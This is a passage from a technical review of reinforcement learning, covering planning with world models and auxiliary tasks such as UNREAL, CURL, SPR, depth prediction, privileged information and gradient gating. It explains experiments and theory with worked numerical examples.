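| Replanning from a new observation after every step | 5 | 30% |
| Replanning, with rollouts long enough to reach most goals | 30 | 47% |
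| Replanning towards expert subgoals five steps ahead | 5 | 76% |

Replanning updates the robot's estimate of where it is but does not correct the score. To use the same amount of computation as the five-step planner, the 30-step planner considered fewer candidates. With six times the computation, it succeeded in 52% of episodes.

Prediction errors matter more when the rollout is long enough to reach the target. With equal computation on eight tasks with targets 20 steps ahead, lengthening the rollout from 5 to 20 steps raised success from 17% to 29% with the learned model and from 4% to 46% with the simulator. The two planners used different distance scores, so prediction errors may explain only part of the simulator's advantage at 20 steps.

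The subgoals came from a run in which an expert had already solved the same episode. Subgoals alone were not enough, since an untrained predictor given the same ones succeeded in 0.8% of episodes in a smaller comparison.

### Choosing among a policy's proposals

A world model can also check actions that another system suggests. Alrasheed and colleagues fine-tuned π₀, a robot policy that takes images and a written instruction, on Meta-World. At each step, π₀ proposed eight action sequences, and the robot began the one that the world model predicted would come closest to a subgoal five steps ahead. Success on the 16 tasks rose from 65% to 77%, and no task got worse. On the seven tasks where the policy had room to improve, checking proposals with the world model gave 82% of the gain from checking them with the simulator.

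Using the world model to choose among the policy's proposals raised success from 25% to 49% on variants of familiar tasks. On tasks with new objects or movements, success rose only from 2.5% to 6.2%, because choosing among proposals doesn't help much when all of them are poor. The gain does not come from prediction alone, since the world model had expert subgoals that the policy lacked. But an untrained predictor with the same subgoals did worse than the policy by itself.

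### Outside the simulator

All the success rates come from one simulated arm, and most comparisons used a single training run. The researchers repeated the ranking test on 2,958 recorded episodes from a real robot. The ranking again weakened with distance, and the learned predictors had ranges of only zero to five recorded steps, or at most one second. No real robot acted on these predictions, so the study didn't test how often a robot would complete a task using them, or whether it could compute 30-step rollouts quickly enough to respond when an object slips. The study also leaves open whether models that learn their latent states together with a value function have the same limits, and how a robot could find nearby subgoals for a task that no expert has just demonstrated.

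## What do auxiliary tasks add to learning from reward?

A prediction can improve an agent even if the agent never uses it to choose an action. An auxiliary task trains an extra output layer, or head, alongside the policy, and this training also changes the representation in the layers they share. Designers usually discard the head afterwards, so the finished agent needs no extra computation, but the changes to the shared representation remain.

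If L_RL is the loss based on reward and L_aux is the auxiliary loss, each part of the network follows a different gradient:

shared layers: ∇L_RL + λ∇L_aux

policy head: ∇L_RL

auxiliary head: λ∇L_aux

For example, suppose one number in the cup robot's latent state is h = wx, where x is the cup's width in the image and w is a shared parameter. The depth head uses h as its estimate of how close the cup is. If x = 2, w = 0.1 and the correct answer is 1, the estimate is 0.2 and the gradient of the squared error with respect to w is 2 × (0.2 − 1) × 2 = −3.2. With λ = 1, a training step of size 0.1 raises w to 0.42 and the estimate to 0.84. After this step, h responds about four times as strongly to the cup's width, even if the episode earned no reward.

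Designers get the targets for auxiliary tasks from the agent's own experience, from sensors or simulator data available only during training, or from related tasks with their own rewards.

### UNREAL

*Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks* (Jaderberg, Mnih and colleagues, 2016) introduced UNREAL, an agent that gets all its extra targets from its own experience. UNREAL adds three auxiliary tasks to A3C, a method that runs many copies of an agent in parallel and trains a policy and a value function. The agent's network processes each image and passes the result to an LSTM, a layer with a memory of earlier steps.

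The first is pixel control. UNREAL divides the central part of the image into a grid of 20 by 20 cells. The reward for each cell is the average change in its pixels since the previous frame, and the network learns which actions would change that cell most over time. For each cell c, the head estimates Q(s, a), the expected return from taking action a in situation s and acting well afterwards. Its loss is

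L_Q⁽ᶜ⁾ = average of [R + γⁿ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]²

where R is the discounted sum of the cell's next n rewards, s′ is the situation after them, and the maximum is over the next action a′. With 17 possible actions, the head outputs 17 × 400 = 6,800 estimates at every step. They imply a separate policy for each cell, but none of these policies ever controls the agent. They learn entirely from what the main policy does.

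In the second task, reward prediction, the network sees three consecutive frames and must predict whether the next reward will be positive, negative or zero. If only one step in 100 brings a reward, a network that always predicts zero is right 99% of the time. UNREAL therefore draws half of the training examples from steps with a reward. A value function trained on this sample would greatly overestimate future reward, but the reward predictor is used only to shape the shared layers, so the skewed sample does no harm.

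The third task, value replay, trains the value function again on sequences from the last 2,000 steps. It provides more practice on an existing target rather than a new one. The whole objective is

L = L_A3C + λ_VR L_VR + λ_PC Σ L_Q⁽ᶜ⁾ + λ_RP L_RP

where VR stands for value replay, PC for pixel control and RP for reward prediction. Jaderberg and colleagues set the first and last weights to 1 and tried a range of values for λ_PC.

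UNREAL averaged 87% of an expert human's score on 13 levels of Labyrinth, a set of three-dimensional games about finding fruit, navigating mazes and tagging opponents, compared with 54% for A3C without the extra tasks. It reached A3C's best score about ten times faster on average. Each of the three tasks helped when added to A3C. However, A3C uses each experience only once while UNREAL replays recent ones, so some of the gain may come from reusing data rather than from the new targets.

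A separate comparison on three mazes added different auxiliary tasks to the same A3C agent. Learning to control pixel changes worked best, followed by predicting the next change and then reconstructing the current image. Reconstruction sped up early learning but led to lower final scores than using no auxiliary task. Jaderberg and colleagues suspect that, as in the example of the leaves and the key, the network concentrated on irrelevant parts of the image instead of the objects that bring rewards.

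Reconstruction can be a good choice. DreamerV3 depended on it heavily, and in *NASDAQ* (2026) a reconstruction loss raised an agent's average normalised score on five simulated movement tasks from 1.55 to 1.79. Observations in such tasks are usually joint angles and speeds, which contain much less irrelevant detail than an image of a maze.

Small differences between targets can still matter. *Latent Action as Intention Enables Efficient Future Imagination for World Action Models* (2026) added two targets to the same robot policy. Predicting a mask, which marks a region of the image, raised the success rate by 0.8 percentage points with few demonstrations and 1.5 with the full data. Predicting optical flow, the movement of each pixel, lowered it by 1.3 and 0.7 points respectively.

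### Comparing views and predicting latent states

Later methods avoided reconstructing pixels. Srinivas, Laskin and Abbeel (2020), in *CURL*, used a contrastive task, in which the network must recognise two altered versions of the same observation. CURL crops each observation twice at random, encodes one crop as a query q and the other as a key k, and compares q with the keys of every observation in the training batch. The loss is

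−log [exp(qᵀWk₊) / Σ exp(qᵀWk)]

where k₊ is the matching key, W is a learned matrix and the sum covers all the keys. If the matching key scores 2 and three others score 0, the network gives the correct match a probability of e²/(e² + 3), or 71%. To raise it, the network must encode what the two crops have in common and what distinguishes this observation from the others.

After 100,000 steps on simulated control tasks, CURL's median score was 1.9 times that of Dreamer. On 26 Atari games with about two hours of play each, the gain was much smaller. CURL's median score was 17.5% of the human score, compared with 16.1% for the learning method it was built on.

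CURL added a contrastive loss, but its cropping also gave the agent more varied images to learn from, so these comparisons can't separate the two effects. Later experiments with a method called RAD, cited in *Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Self-Predictive Representations* (Schwarzer, Anand and colleagues, 2020), suggest that most of CURL's benefit came from altering the images, not from the contrastive loss.

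Their own method, SPR, predicts the agent's future latent states. Starting from the current latent state, a small transition model takes the recorded actions and predicts the next five states. The loss is

−Σ cos(ŷₜ₊ₖ, yₜ₊ₖ), for k = 1 to 5

where ŷ is a prediction and y is the encoder's summary of the frame that actually followed. Training treats y as fixed, which helps to prevent collapse. V-JEPA 2-AC makes similar predictions and plans with them, but SPR uses them only to shape the encoder.

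Schwarzer and colleagues compared several versions on the same 26 games. All trained on altered images, so the table isolates the effect of the prediction task. A score of 0 corresponds to random play and 1 to a human player.

| Auxiliary task | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.480 | 0.346 |
| Match two versions of the same frame | 0.507 | 0.271 |
| Predict one step ahead | 0.570 | 0.301 |
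| Predict up to five steps ahead | 0.704 | 0.415 |
| Predict up to five steps ahead, with squared error instead of cosine | 0.047 | 0.040 |

The full method's median score was 55% higher than the best earlier result, but only 20% higher than that of the version with no auxiliary task. Compared with that version, matching frames and predicting one step ahead each raised the mean but lowered the median. Schwarzer and colleagues warn that a handful of games can determine the median, so these two versions may not have been worse overall. Only five-step prediction improved both measures. The version trained with squared error scored little better than random play, which Schwarzer and colleagues attribute to collapse.

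Later agents have far exceeded these Atari scores. Researchers have also trained agents to predict observations other than images. For example, some language agents learn to predict a terminal's output.

### Depth and familiar places

Auxiliary targets can come from sensors other than the camera, providing information that the image contains only indirectly. In *Learning to Navigate in Complex Environments*, Mirowski, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) trained agents to find a goal in three-dimensional mazes from colour images. One auxiliary head was trained to estimate depth at 64 points in the image by choosing among eight distance ranges for each point, with the correct answers supplied by the simulator. Another was trained to recognise loop closures, meaning returns to a place the agent had already visited. The label was 1 if the agent was within one square of an earlier position and had been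 more than two squares away in between.

Both tasks relate to navigation. Depth shows where the walls and openings are, and recognising a familiar place requires some memory of the route. The table compares agents by the area under their learning curves, which is larger for an agent that learns faster or ends with a higher score. Each number is the average of the five best of 64 runs with different settings.

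| Maze | No auxiliary task | Reward prediction | Depth prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-shaped, goal in one of four arms | 143.3 | 128.2 | 203.5 |
| Small, fixed goal | 60.1 | 86.9 | 104.3 |
| Large, fixed goal | 59.9 | 100.6 | 157.6 |
| Small, new goal each episode | 45.5 | 54.4 | 71.1 |
| Large, new goal each episode | 37.0 | 68.3 | 82.1 |

In this table, the depth head takes its input from the LSTM, so its errors also shape the agent's memory. Agents with depth prediction did best in every maze, but they also handled rewards differently. Without depth prediction, training was unstable unless the researchers capped large rewards, so a goal no longer counted for ten times as much as an apple. The agents with depth prediction could use the full rewards. Some of their advantage may therefore come from a more accurate reward, although the auxiliary task made this reward usable.

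For agents that already predicted depth, learning to recognise familiar places increased the area under the learning curve by only 1% to 5%. Agents whose only auxiliary task was predicting depth from the LSTM did slightly better than agents with every auxiliary task.

Mirowski and colleagues also gave agents the depth map as an input instead of a target. These agents did worse than the ones trained to predict depth, even though they received exact depth and didn't have to infer it. A depth input adds no training error, so the network must still learn how to use it from rare rewards. Predicting depth produces an error at 64 points in every frame, which trains the shared layers whether or not the agent finds the goal.

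Auxiliary tasks may do more than speed up learning. In the large maze with changing goals, a simpler agent without auxiliary tasks scored 57 after 120 million frames and 90 after 240 million. The agent with depth prediction scored 103 after 120 million. A small classifier could identify this agent's location from its memory 72% of the time, compared with 64% for the simpler agent after twice as much training. The comparison is not exact, because the agent with depth prediction also had a second memory layer and received its velocity as an input.

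### Facts from the simulator

A simulator contains much more information than it displays. In *Playing FPS Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Lample and Chaplot (2016) used this extra information to train an agent for the shooting game Doom. Their first agents fired constantly, which would hit any enemy that happened to cross the line of fire. A small penalty for using ammunition didn't stop this, and a large one stopped them from firing at all. The researchers concluded that the agents could not recognise enemies reliably.

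They changed the game engine to output whether an enemy was visible in each frame, and added a head that predicted this from the image. Within a few hours, its predictions were right 90% of the time. After 65 hours of training, the best agent with this head had more than four kills per death, while the best without it had fewer than two. They also tried detecting enemies with a separate network and giving its predictions to the agent as an input. This did not improve on the original agent, which is further evidence that the benefit comes from sharing layers.

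Their complete system kept the head after training. When it detected no enemy, a second network took over and explored the map.

The target can also be a description in words. In *State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning*, Nasir, James and colleagues (2026) trained agents in small grid worlds where the agents had to discover hidden rules, such as which objects combine to make a new one. The agents saw only a small area and were rewarded only for completing the task. An extra head had to produce five short lines stating the agent's position, goal, current subgoal, the effect of its last action and what it was carrying. The simulator and the agent's value estimates supplied the target text, which the policy never received as input.

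The study compared this method, STRAT, with an otherwise identical agent on 60 tasks in four groups of 15, with ten training runs each:

- When the goal object was already on the grid, both agents solved the tasks easily.
- When the agent had to make the object by walking and picking things up, STRAT did better on every task, often by a wide margin.
- When the agent also had to place one object beside another, both scored poorly, but STRAT did considerably better on almost half of the tasks.
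- When the agent had to line up objects along the way, both failed.

On one task from the second group, describing only the goal and subgoal gave poor results, while describing only the position and last action worked well. The goal is probably the same throughout a task, so the head can learn to output it without encoding anything about the current situation. The position changes constantly, and predicting it requires the agent to track its movements.

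The easy tasks left no room for improvement. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026) found a similar pattern in puzzles with a hidden state. Making the agent predict the true state added almost nothing where the agent had already learned to track it from reward, and helped more where the basic method performed poorly. In the hardest STRAT tasks, however, better knowledge of the situation was not enough, perhaps because the agent almost never received a reward.

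### Privileged information

Depth maps and enemy labels are examples of privileged information, which is available during training but not when the finished agent acts. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) includes contact forces, exact object positions and terrain shape among the things a simulator can provide but a real robot often can't measure. Privileged information may also come from real sensors. For example, a manufacturer could fit expensive laser scanners to a few training cars and use them to improve a policy for cars that have only cameras.

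*Privileged Sensing Scaffolds Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Springer and colleagues, 2024) explains that an auxiliary target is one of several ways to use this information. The table compares the main ones.

| Use of the privileged information | What happens in training | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Auxiliary target | The policy's network learns to predict it | It helps only if the network can infer the information from its own observations |
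| Input to the value function | The value function judges situations with information the policy lacks | Two situations may look the same to the policy but have different values |
| Input to a teacher policy | A student learns to copy a better-informed teacher | The student may not be able to tell why the teacher acted as it did |
| Input to a world model | The policy practises in a more accurate imagined world | The model must also imagine what the policy's own sensors would register |

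Neither imitation nor an auxiliary task can teach a network to infer something its observations don't reveal. Suppose a cup stands behind one of two boxes, and only the teacher knows which. The teacher always reaches directly for the cup. A student that copies the teacher without seeing the cup can do no better than reach left half the time and right half the time. It will never learn to look behind a box first, because the teacher never needs to. If the student is also trained to predict where the cup is, its best prediction is 50% for each box, and the training teaches the network nothing about the cup's location.

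Hu and colleagues combined several of these uses in Scaffolder, a method based on DreamerV3. It gives the world model and the value function access to the privileged sensors, and it trains the policy's latent state to predict the sensors' readings. A second policy with access to all the sensors collects half of the experience. On ten simulated tasks, such as a robot jumping hurdles without vision, Scaffolder clearly outperformed earlier methods and often matched policies that kept the extra sensors. Every component contributed, but how much depended on the task.

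Privileged targets can also replace image reconstruction. The world model in *Accelerating Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with State-Space World Models* (2025) receives camera images but learns to reconstruct the simulator's record of the robot's state. The latent state does not need to encode irrelevant scenery, because that record leaves it out.

Walking robots often continue to use the prediction after training. *RAIWAY* (2026) describes two common designs. In one, an estimator predicts specific privileged quantities. In the other, a network learns to reproduce a compressed summary of them from the robot's recent joint and motion-sensor readings. The policy receives these estimates as inputs. Hu and colleagues report impressive results from policies of this kind in walking and in handling objects, so the approach does not always fail as it did in Doom.

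### Related tasks and exploration

The auxiliary tasks described so far change what the network represents, but the main policy still collects most or all of the experience. If that policy never reaches a reward, a good representation may not be enough. *Learning by Playing* (Riedmiller, Hafner and colleagues, 2018) addresses this with Scheduled Auxiliary Control (SAC-X), in which a robot also practises simpler skills.

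The main test was to stack one block on another, with a reward only for a completed stack. Auxiliary tasks gave separate rewards for touching a block, moving it, or bringing it near the other block. Each task had its own policy, and all the policies shared layers of one network.

For example, suppose random movements touch a block in one episode out of 20, and one touch in 50 happens to lift it. A robot moving at random will then lift the block about once in 1,000 episodes, but a robot that has learned to touch the block reliably will lift it about once in 50. Lifting in turn makes an accidental stack more likely.

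Each episode follows the same steps:

1. A scheduler chooses a skill, and the robot practises it for 180 time steps.
2. The scheduler chooses again for the remaining 180 steps, starting from wherever the first skill left the robot and the blocks.
3. The system stores every step together with its reward under every task.
4. All the policies learn from all the stored experience.

Because of the fourth step, an accidental lift while the robot practises touching also trains the lifting policy. For this to work, the designer must be able to compute each auxiliary reward for any recorded time step. *What, not how* (2020), which applies the method to an insertion task, states this assumption.

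The simplest scheduler chooses skills at random. A learned scheduler favours those that have recently led to reward on the main task:

P(skill) ∝ exp(average main-task return after choosing it / η)

The average covers the last 50 episodes. The temperature η controls how often the scheduler tries skills that seem less useful.

Riedmiller and colleagues also tested a version that trained all the auxiliary policies but never let them control the robot. This helps separate the benefits of better exploration from those of a better representation.

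| Method | Does it learn the auxiliary tasks? | Which policy controls the robot? | Result on stacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG, a standard method | No | Main task | Never learned |
| No scheduling | Yes | Main task | Learned late and unreliably |
| Random scheduling | Yes | All, chosen at random | Learned in every run |
| Learned scheduling | Yes | All, with a preference for useful ones | Learned in every run, and faster |

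The last three methods have the same auxiliary objectives and shared layers, so the improvement from scheduling comes from the experience that the skills generate. The difference between the first two rows is harder to interpret, because DDPG also uses a different learning algorithm. That difference also isn't purely due to representation. Riedmiller and colleagues suggest that the shared layers made the main policy more likely to touch and lift the block, which would itself have led to more useful experience. The same can happen in UNREAL, where the pixel-control policies never act but a better representation can help the main policy reach rewards it would otherwise have missed.

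Which skill the robot practises matters more as the task gets longer. In a harder test, the robot had to open a box and put two blocks inside, with 15 auxiliary tasks to practise. It succeeded only with the learned scheduler. With random scheduling, it learned to put one block in the box but not both.

The method also worked on a real robot arm that started with no training. With auxiliary rewards for opening its fingers, closing them and moving close to a block, the arm learned to lift the block in about 1,200 episodes, or 10 hours. It then succeeded in every one of about 50 test trials. The researchers first simplified the controls to four numbers, three for moving the hand and one for the fingers. Their simulations had indicated that learning to control every joint separately would take several days of continuous practice.

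## When does an auxiliary task help, and when does it do harm?

An auxiliary task can be essential on one problem and harmful on another. *Relative Entropy Pathwise Policy Optimization* (2025) reports this for a loss that trains part of an agent to predict its own next latent state, and recommends testing the loss separately on each application. Researchers have offered three main explanations for why auxiliary tasks can help: they send gradients to the shared layers more often, they produce features that reward alone would not, and they help the latent state keep more independent dimensions.

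### More frequent gradients

*Work in Progress* (2020) suggests that auxiliary tasks may help by providing denser gradients, which could drive the network towards good features faster. Lyle and Rowland (2021), in *On The Effect of Auxiliary Tasks on Representation Dynamics*, describe what can happen without these tasks. Suppose an agent estimates value as V = w · h, where h is the latent state and w is a set of output weights. Training changes h in proportion to the prediction error times w. An agent that has never found a reward can make all its predictions correct by shrinking w towards zero. If w has fallen from 1 to 0.01, the first success changes h only a hundredth as much as it would have before. An auxiliary head has its own weights, so it can keep training the shared layers before the agent finds a reward.

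This explanation fits the maze agents that learned more from predicting depth than from receiving it as an input. But frequent gradients alone don't guarantee that an auxiliary task will help. Image reconstruction also provides them, yet it lowered final scores in similar mazes.

### Features that reward alone would not produce

A network can predict the value of a single policy with only one feature, the value itself. That feature may be of little use for finding a better policy. Bellemare, Dabney and colleagues tested this in a four-room grid of 104 squares in *A Geometric Perspective on Optimal Representations for Reinforcement Learning* (2019). They trained networks to predict values, then trained new policies on the resulting features.

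When the network had learned the value of one random policy, its features represented roughly how far away the goal was and little else. New policies trained on those features did badly, even with more features. Learning the values of 1,000 specially chosen policies instead gave the network features that marked out rooms and routes, and new policies trained on these did much better.

Bellemare and colleagues also proved which features such tasks produce. If a network has d features and must predict many value functions with the lowest total squared error, the best features are the first d principal components of those functions, the patterns that account for most of their size. Suppose a network has one feature to describe two squares, and three tasks assign the squares the values (2, 2), (3, 3) and (1, −1). The best feature has the same value in both squares, which fits the first two tasks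 perfectly and the third not at all. If the main task depends on the difference between the squares, the network's only feature cannot help with it.

### Patterns that persist

Another line of theory studies how features change during training and relates them to how the agent moves. Suppose a robot wanders between two rooms and has a 5% chance of changing rooms at each step. A feature that is +1 in one room and −1 in the other has an expected next value of 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9 times its current value. The floor has light and dark tiles, and the robot moves to the other colour on 45% of steps. A feature that is +1 on light tiles and −1 on dark ones has an expected next value of only 0.1 times its current value. Both features are eigenvectors of the transition matrix P, which contains the probability of moving from each situation to each other one, with eigenvalues 0.9 and 0.1.

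Lyle and Rowland analyse a network that makes a very large number of value predictions from the same features. When there is no reward, the part of the features that follows a pattern with eigenvalue λ shrinks during training as

exp(−(1 − γλ)t)

where t is the amount of training. With γ = 0.9 and t = 10, the room pattern falls to 15% of its original size and the tile pattern to 0.01%. The features therefore come to describe rooms rather than tiles, although nobody rewarded the robot for knowing where it was. But they also approach zero, which is dangerous for an agent that may wait a long time for its first reward.

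The proposed remedy is to invent random reward functions and train extra heads to predict their returns. These returns are not zero, so the features do not vanish. In the example, training multiplies a random room pattern by 1/(1 − 0.81), or 5.3, and a random tile pattern by only 1.1. Lyle and Rowland added such heads to an Atari agent, which generally did well in games with rare rewards, including Montezuma's Revenge. To their surprise, the agent also improved in games with frequent rewards, though training was unstable in Seaquest.

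The proofs assume fixed output weights and equal training on every situation. When Lyle and Rowland let the weights change in a small grid world, a feature first resembled a smooth, room-like pattern but ended up varying sharply between neighbouring squares.

Predicting future latent states also favours persistent patterns. *Understanding Self-Predictive Learning for Reinforcement Learning* proves that, in a simplified linear model, training never reduces a score that equals the sum of λ² when the features are eigenvectors. With one feature, the room pattern scores 0.81 and the tile pattern 0.01. The proof assumes that the predictor is always the best one for the current features, all situations are equally common, and moving from A to B is as likely as moving from B to A. The last condition fails if a robot can break a cup but not repair it. Even when all three conditions hold, training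 can stop before it reaches the highest score.

If the reward depends on tile colour, a robot with one feature that is trained only on self-prediction will probably lose the information it needs. *When does Self-Prediction help?* (Voelcker, Kastner and colleagues, 2024) shows in a linear model that adding the reward-based loss can solve this problem, because the two losses together still permit features that represent the value exactly. Reconstructing the next observation gives better features than self-prediction when each is the only objective, but combining reconstruction with the reward-based loss can rule out an exact representation of the value.

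Their experiments on five simplified Atari games, with 30 runs each, partly support this. Latent prediction beat reconstruction in three of the five games as an auxiliary task, but reconstruction did much better as the only source of features, where latent prediction learned no relevant features in several cases. In Seaquest, which has the rarest rewards, reconstruction worked better alone than together with the reward-based loss.

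### Loss of rank

The rank of a representation is the number of independent directions in which its latent states vary. A network may have 100 features but a rank near 1 if they all rise and fall together. One measure, the effective rank, is the exponential of the entropy of the directions' relative sizes. In the two-room example, the effective rank is 2 when the room and tile patterns are equal in size, and about 1.01 after training has shrunk them to 15% and 0.01% of their original size.

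*Implicit Under-Parameterization Inhibits Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) found that rank often collapses when agents train their value estimates on other value estimates, as most methods do. The collapse came earlier when the agent made more training updates, persisted with four times as much recorded Atari play, and was strongly associated with poor performance.

Auxiliary tasks can prevent this loss, but it is harder to show that this is why they help. Nasir and colleagues found that an agent trained with STRAT, the grid-world method that teaches agents to describe their situation in words, kept its effective rank, while an otherwise identical agent lost much of it. They note that rank also rises when an agent learns to complete its task, so the higher rank may partly result from success.

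### What a target forces the network to keep

*Why and How Auxiliary Tasks Improve JEPA Representations* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proves a more exact result about which distinctions survive. A joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, is a model such as V-JEPA 2-AC that predicts latent states instead of pixels. Without safeguards, its latent states can collapse. Yu and colleagues add a head that predicts another quantity, such as the reward. They assume that the environment has no randomness and that training reduces both the latent-prediction loss and the head's loss to zero.

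Under these assumptions, two observations must have different latent states if p differs between them now or would differ after the same sequence of actions. If their latent states were equal, the predictor would keep them equal after every action, and the head would give both observations the same value of p now and at every later step. At least one of those values would be wrong, so the losses could not all be zero.

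The test used images containing zero to eight objects, with actions that add or remove one. The reward was 1 at a single chosen count and 0 otherwise. If that count is 4, images with one and two objects both earn 0, but adding two objects brings only the two-object image to 4, so the network must distinguish them. Training on both the reward loss and the prediction loss produced nine clusters of latent states, one for each count. The reward loss alone separated the images only coarsely, and the prediction loss alone collapsed them all into one cluster.

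The theorem guarantees that the latent states keep the necessary distinctions, but they may also keep irrelevant ones. The clusters sometimes spread into large blobs during training, and Yu and colleagues plotted them at their most compact. When the head instead had to predict 256 random combinations of pixels, the latent states kept the objects' positions and some of their colours and shapes, but no longer grouped the images by count.

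### Conflicting gradients

Even an informative auxiliary task can interfere with the main one. Suppose both tasks depend on the same two parameters. The main task improves fastest when the parameters change in the direction (1, 0), and the auxiliary task in the direction (−0.6, 0.8). For small steps, progress on the main task is proportional to the first component of the combined update, which the auxiliary task's −0.6 reduces.

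With an auxiliary weight of 1, the sum is (0.4, 0.8), which keeps 40% of the main task's progress. With a weight of 2, it is (−0.2, 1.6), and the main task gets worse. The auxiliary task does harm once its weight exceeds 1/0.6, or about 1.67.

The cosine between the two directions is −0.6, and a negative cosine means that they conflict. *Adapting Auxiliary Losses Using Gradient Similarity* (Du, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) proposed cosine gating, which drops the auxiliary gradient in the shared layers whenever the cosine is negative. Gradient projection removes only the conflicting part, which here is the −0.6 in the first parameter, so the auxiliary direction becomes (0, 0.8) and the sum becomes (1, 0.8).

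The best-known projection method, PCGrad, from *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (2020), treats both tasks equally, so it also removes the part of the main direction that conflicts with the auxiliary one, which leaves (0.64, 0.48).

| Method | Main progress, weight 1 | Main progress, weight 2 | Auxiliary progress, weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the gradients | 0.40 | −0.20 | 0.40 |
| Cosine gating | 1.00 | 1.00 | −0.60 |
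| Project only the auxiliary gradient | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.04 |
| PCGrad | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

PCGrad is a sensible compromise when both tasks matter, but an auxiliary task matters only if it helps the main one. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) adds that PCGrad is guaranteed to converge only for two tasks with convex (bowl-shaped) losses. Even then, it may settle at a compromise between the tasks instead of the main task's best point.

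### Gating in practice

Du and colleagues prove that gating still reaches a local minimum of the main loss if the steps are small enough. It may take longer than training without the auxiliary task.

The researchers tested gating in grid worlds with prizes of 5 and 10 points. They trained a teacher policy to collect the prizes, then removed the 10-point ones. A new agent then trained on reward, with imitation of the outdated teacher as its auxiliary task. After 10,000 training steps, averaged over 1,000 pairs of worlds, agents earned slightly more than 1 point per episode with reward alone, 0 with imitation alone, and about 1 with the two losses added together. With gating, they earned about 3 and reached the reward-only score in a third of the steps.

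When the teacher was perfect for the new task, however, adding the losses worked better. The gradients came from small samples, and their noise sometimes made a helpful teacher appear to conflict with the reward. The test also has a problem when rewards are rare. As long as every attempt fails, the basic policy gradient is zero, so the agent has nothing to compare the auxiliary gradient with, and the test is uninformative when the agent most needs help.

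The cosine also measures only a step's immediate effect. A step that briefly worsens the main task could build features that improve it later, though Du and colleagues did not see this happen. A cosine of 1 is not ideal either, because an auxiliary gradient that points the same way as the main one only makes the step longer.

### Choosing the target: STRAT

The STRAT experiments from September 2026 show how much the choice of target matters. Only 24 of the 90 words and symbols in the full description ever change. One of those 24 indicates whether the last action brought the agent closer to success, judged by the change in the agent's own value estimate.

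STRAT helped most on tasks of medium difficulty and made almost no difference on the easiest and the hardest. Nasir and colleagues removed parts of the description on two of the medium tasks.

| What the agent describes | First task | Second task |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Failed | Failed |
| Goal and subgoal only | Poor | Failed |
| Everything except position | Poor | Worse than on the first task |
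| Position and last action only | Good | Good |
| Everything except the last action | Good | Good |
| Everything | Good | Lower average than the two versions above |

Leaving out the position did serious damage. The researchers also measured how easily a separate small network could read facts from the latent state. With the full description, it became steadily easier to read whether the target object was in view, but not with goals and subgoals alone. The second task shows that a longer description was not always better. Since there were only two tasks, the successful versions could easily rank differently on other tasks.

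### Masks and optical flow

*Latent Action as Intention Enables Efficient Future Imagination for World Action Models* also compared targets within one robot system, and found that predicting masks of human hands or the robot's arm and gripper helped, while predicting optical flow hurt. The experiment used these targets to train the encoder that turns video into latent action codes. They affected the robot's policy only indirectly, because the policy later learned to predict those codes.

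| Extra target for the encoder | Success with a tenth of the demonstrations | Success with all demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.8% | 79.3% |
| Optical flow | 63.5% | 78.6% |
| Mask | 65.6% | 80.8% |

One possible reason is that much of the video came from head-mounted cameras. When such a camera turns, the whole image moves, so optical flow includes a lot of motion unrelated to the hands. But the differences are small. Each figure comes from 24 simulated tasks with 50 attempts each, and chance alone would typically produce differences of 1.6 to 2 percentage points. The order is somewhat more believable because it is the same in both columns.

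### Generating tasks automatically

Generating auxiliary targets automatically could spare designers from testing each one by hand. Most of the direct evidence on this approach comes from image classification. *Self-Supervised Generalisation with Meta Auxiliary Learning* (2019) presents MAXL, in which one network generates extra labels for each image and a second learns to predict them along with the real ones. The first network is trained according to how well the second does on the main task. The gradients from the generated labels had a positive cosine similarity with the main-task gradient throughout training.

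In *Generating Auxiliary Tasks with Reinforcement Learning*, Goldfeder, So and Lipson (2025) replaced MAXL's complicated gradient calculation with a reinforcement learning agent. The agent labels a batch of images, the classifier trains on it, and the agent receives a higher reward if the classifier's main loss is lower afterward. The table shows accuracy at sorting images into 20 broad categories.

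| Source of the auxiliary labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 71.9% |
| People | 75.5% |
| MAXL | 76.0% |
| Reinforcement learning agent | 76.2% |

Automatic labels matched human ones, which is most useful where human labels are expensive. Most of the gain came from having finer categories at all, since the human labels already provided 3.6 of the 4.3 percentage points.

For agents that act, Goldfeder and colleagues cite methods that learn which quantities are worth predicting, or generate candidate features and keep the useful ones by trial and error. Bellemare and colleagues generated their 1,000 tasks automatically, by giving each square a random positive or negative weight and finding the policy with the highest weighted sum of values. These tasks worked much better than predicting the values of random policies, almost all of which avoided the goal. But generating them required a complete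 model of the grid, and finding the exact best policy for each set of weights is intractable in large environments. Random rewards take much less computation, and they have at least worked in Atari games.

### Conditions that favour a benefit

No single measurement reliably predicts whether an auxiliary task will help, but several conditions make it more likely:

- **The agent sometimes succeeds but learns too little from its rewards.** An agent that already solves the task has little to gain, and one that never succeeds may need help with exploration instead.
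- **The target depends on something the main task needs.** Nasir and colleagues add that it should not be readable directly from the current observation, so that the agent must remember or infer it.
- **The policy behind a predicted value visits useful places.** *What makes useful auxiliary tasks in reinforcement learning* (2022) investigates this choice as a possible reason for the field's mixed results.
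- **The observations contain few predictable distractions.** When Voelcker and colleagues added two unrelated copies of another game to the agent's input, several agents learned nothing and no auxiliary task had a clear advantage. Random noise did less harm.
- **The network has room for both tasks.** *Predictive Auxiliary Objectives in Deep RL Mimic Learning in the Brain* found that prediction helped small networks most, so limited capacity is not always a reason to avoid an auxiliary task. It becomes one when the target needs features that the main task does not.
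- **The two gradients seldom conflict.** If they conflict only late in training, the designer can reduce the auxiliary weight at that point and keep the early benefit.

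## Must a robot predict the future while it acts, or only during training?

Designers usually discard an auxiliary head after training. Researchers disagree about whether a robot trained to predict video can likewise stop predicting when it acts. Generating video can take most of the robot's computing time, so skipping it could let the robot react faster.

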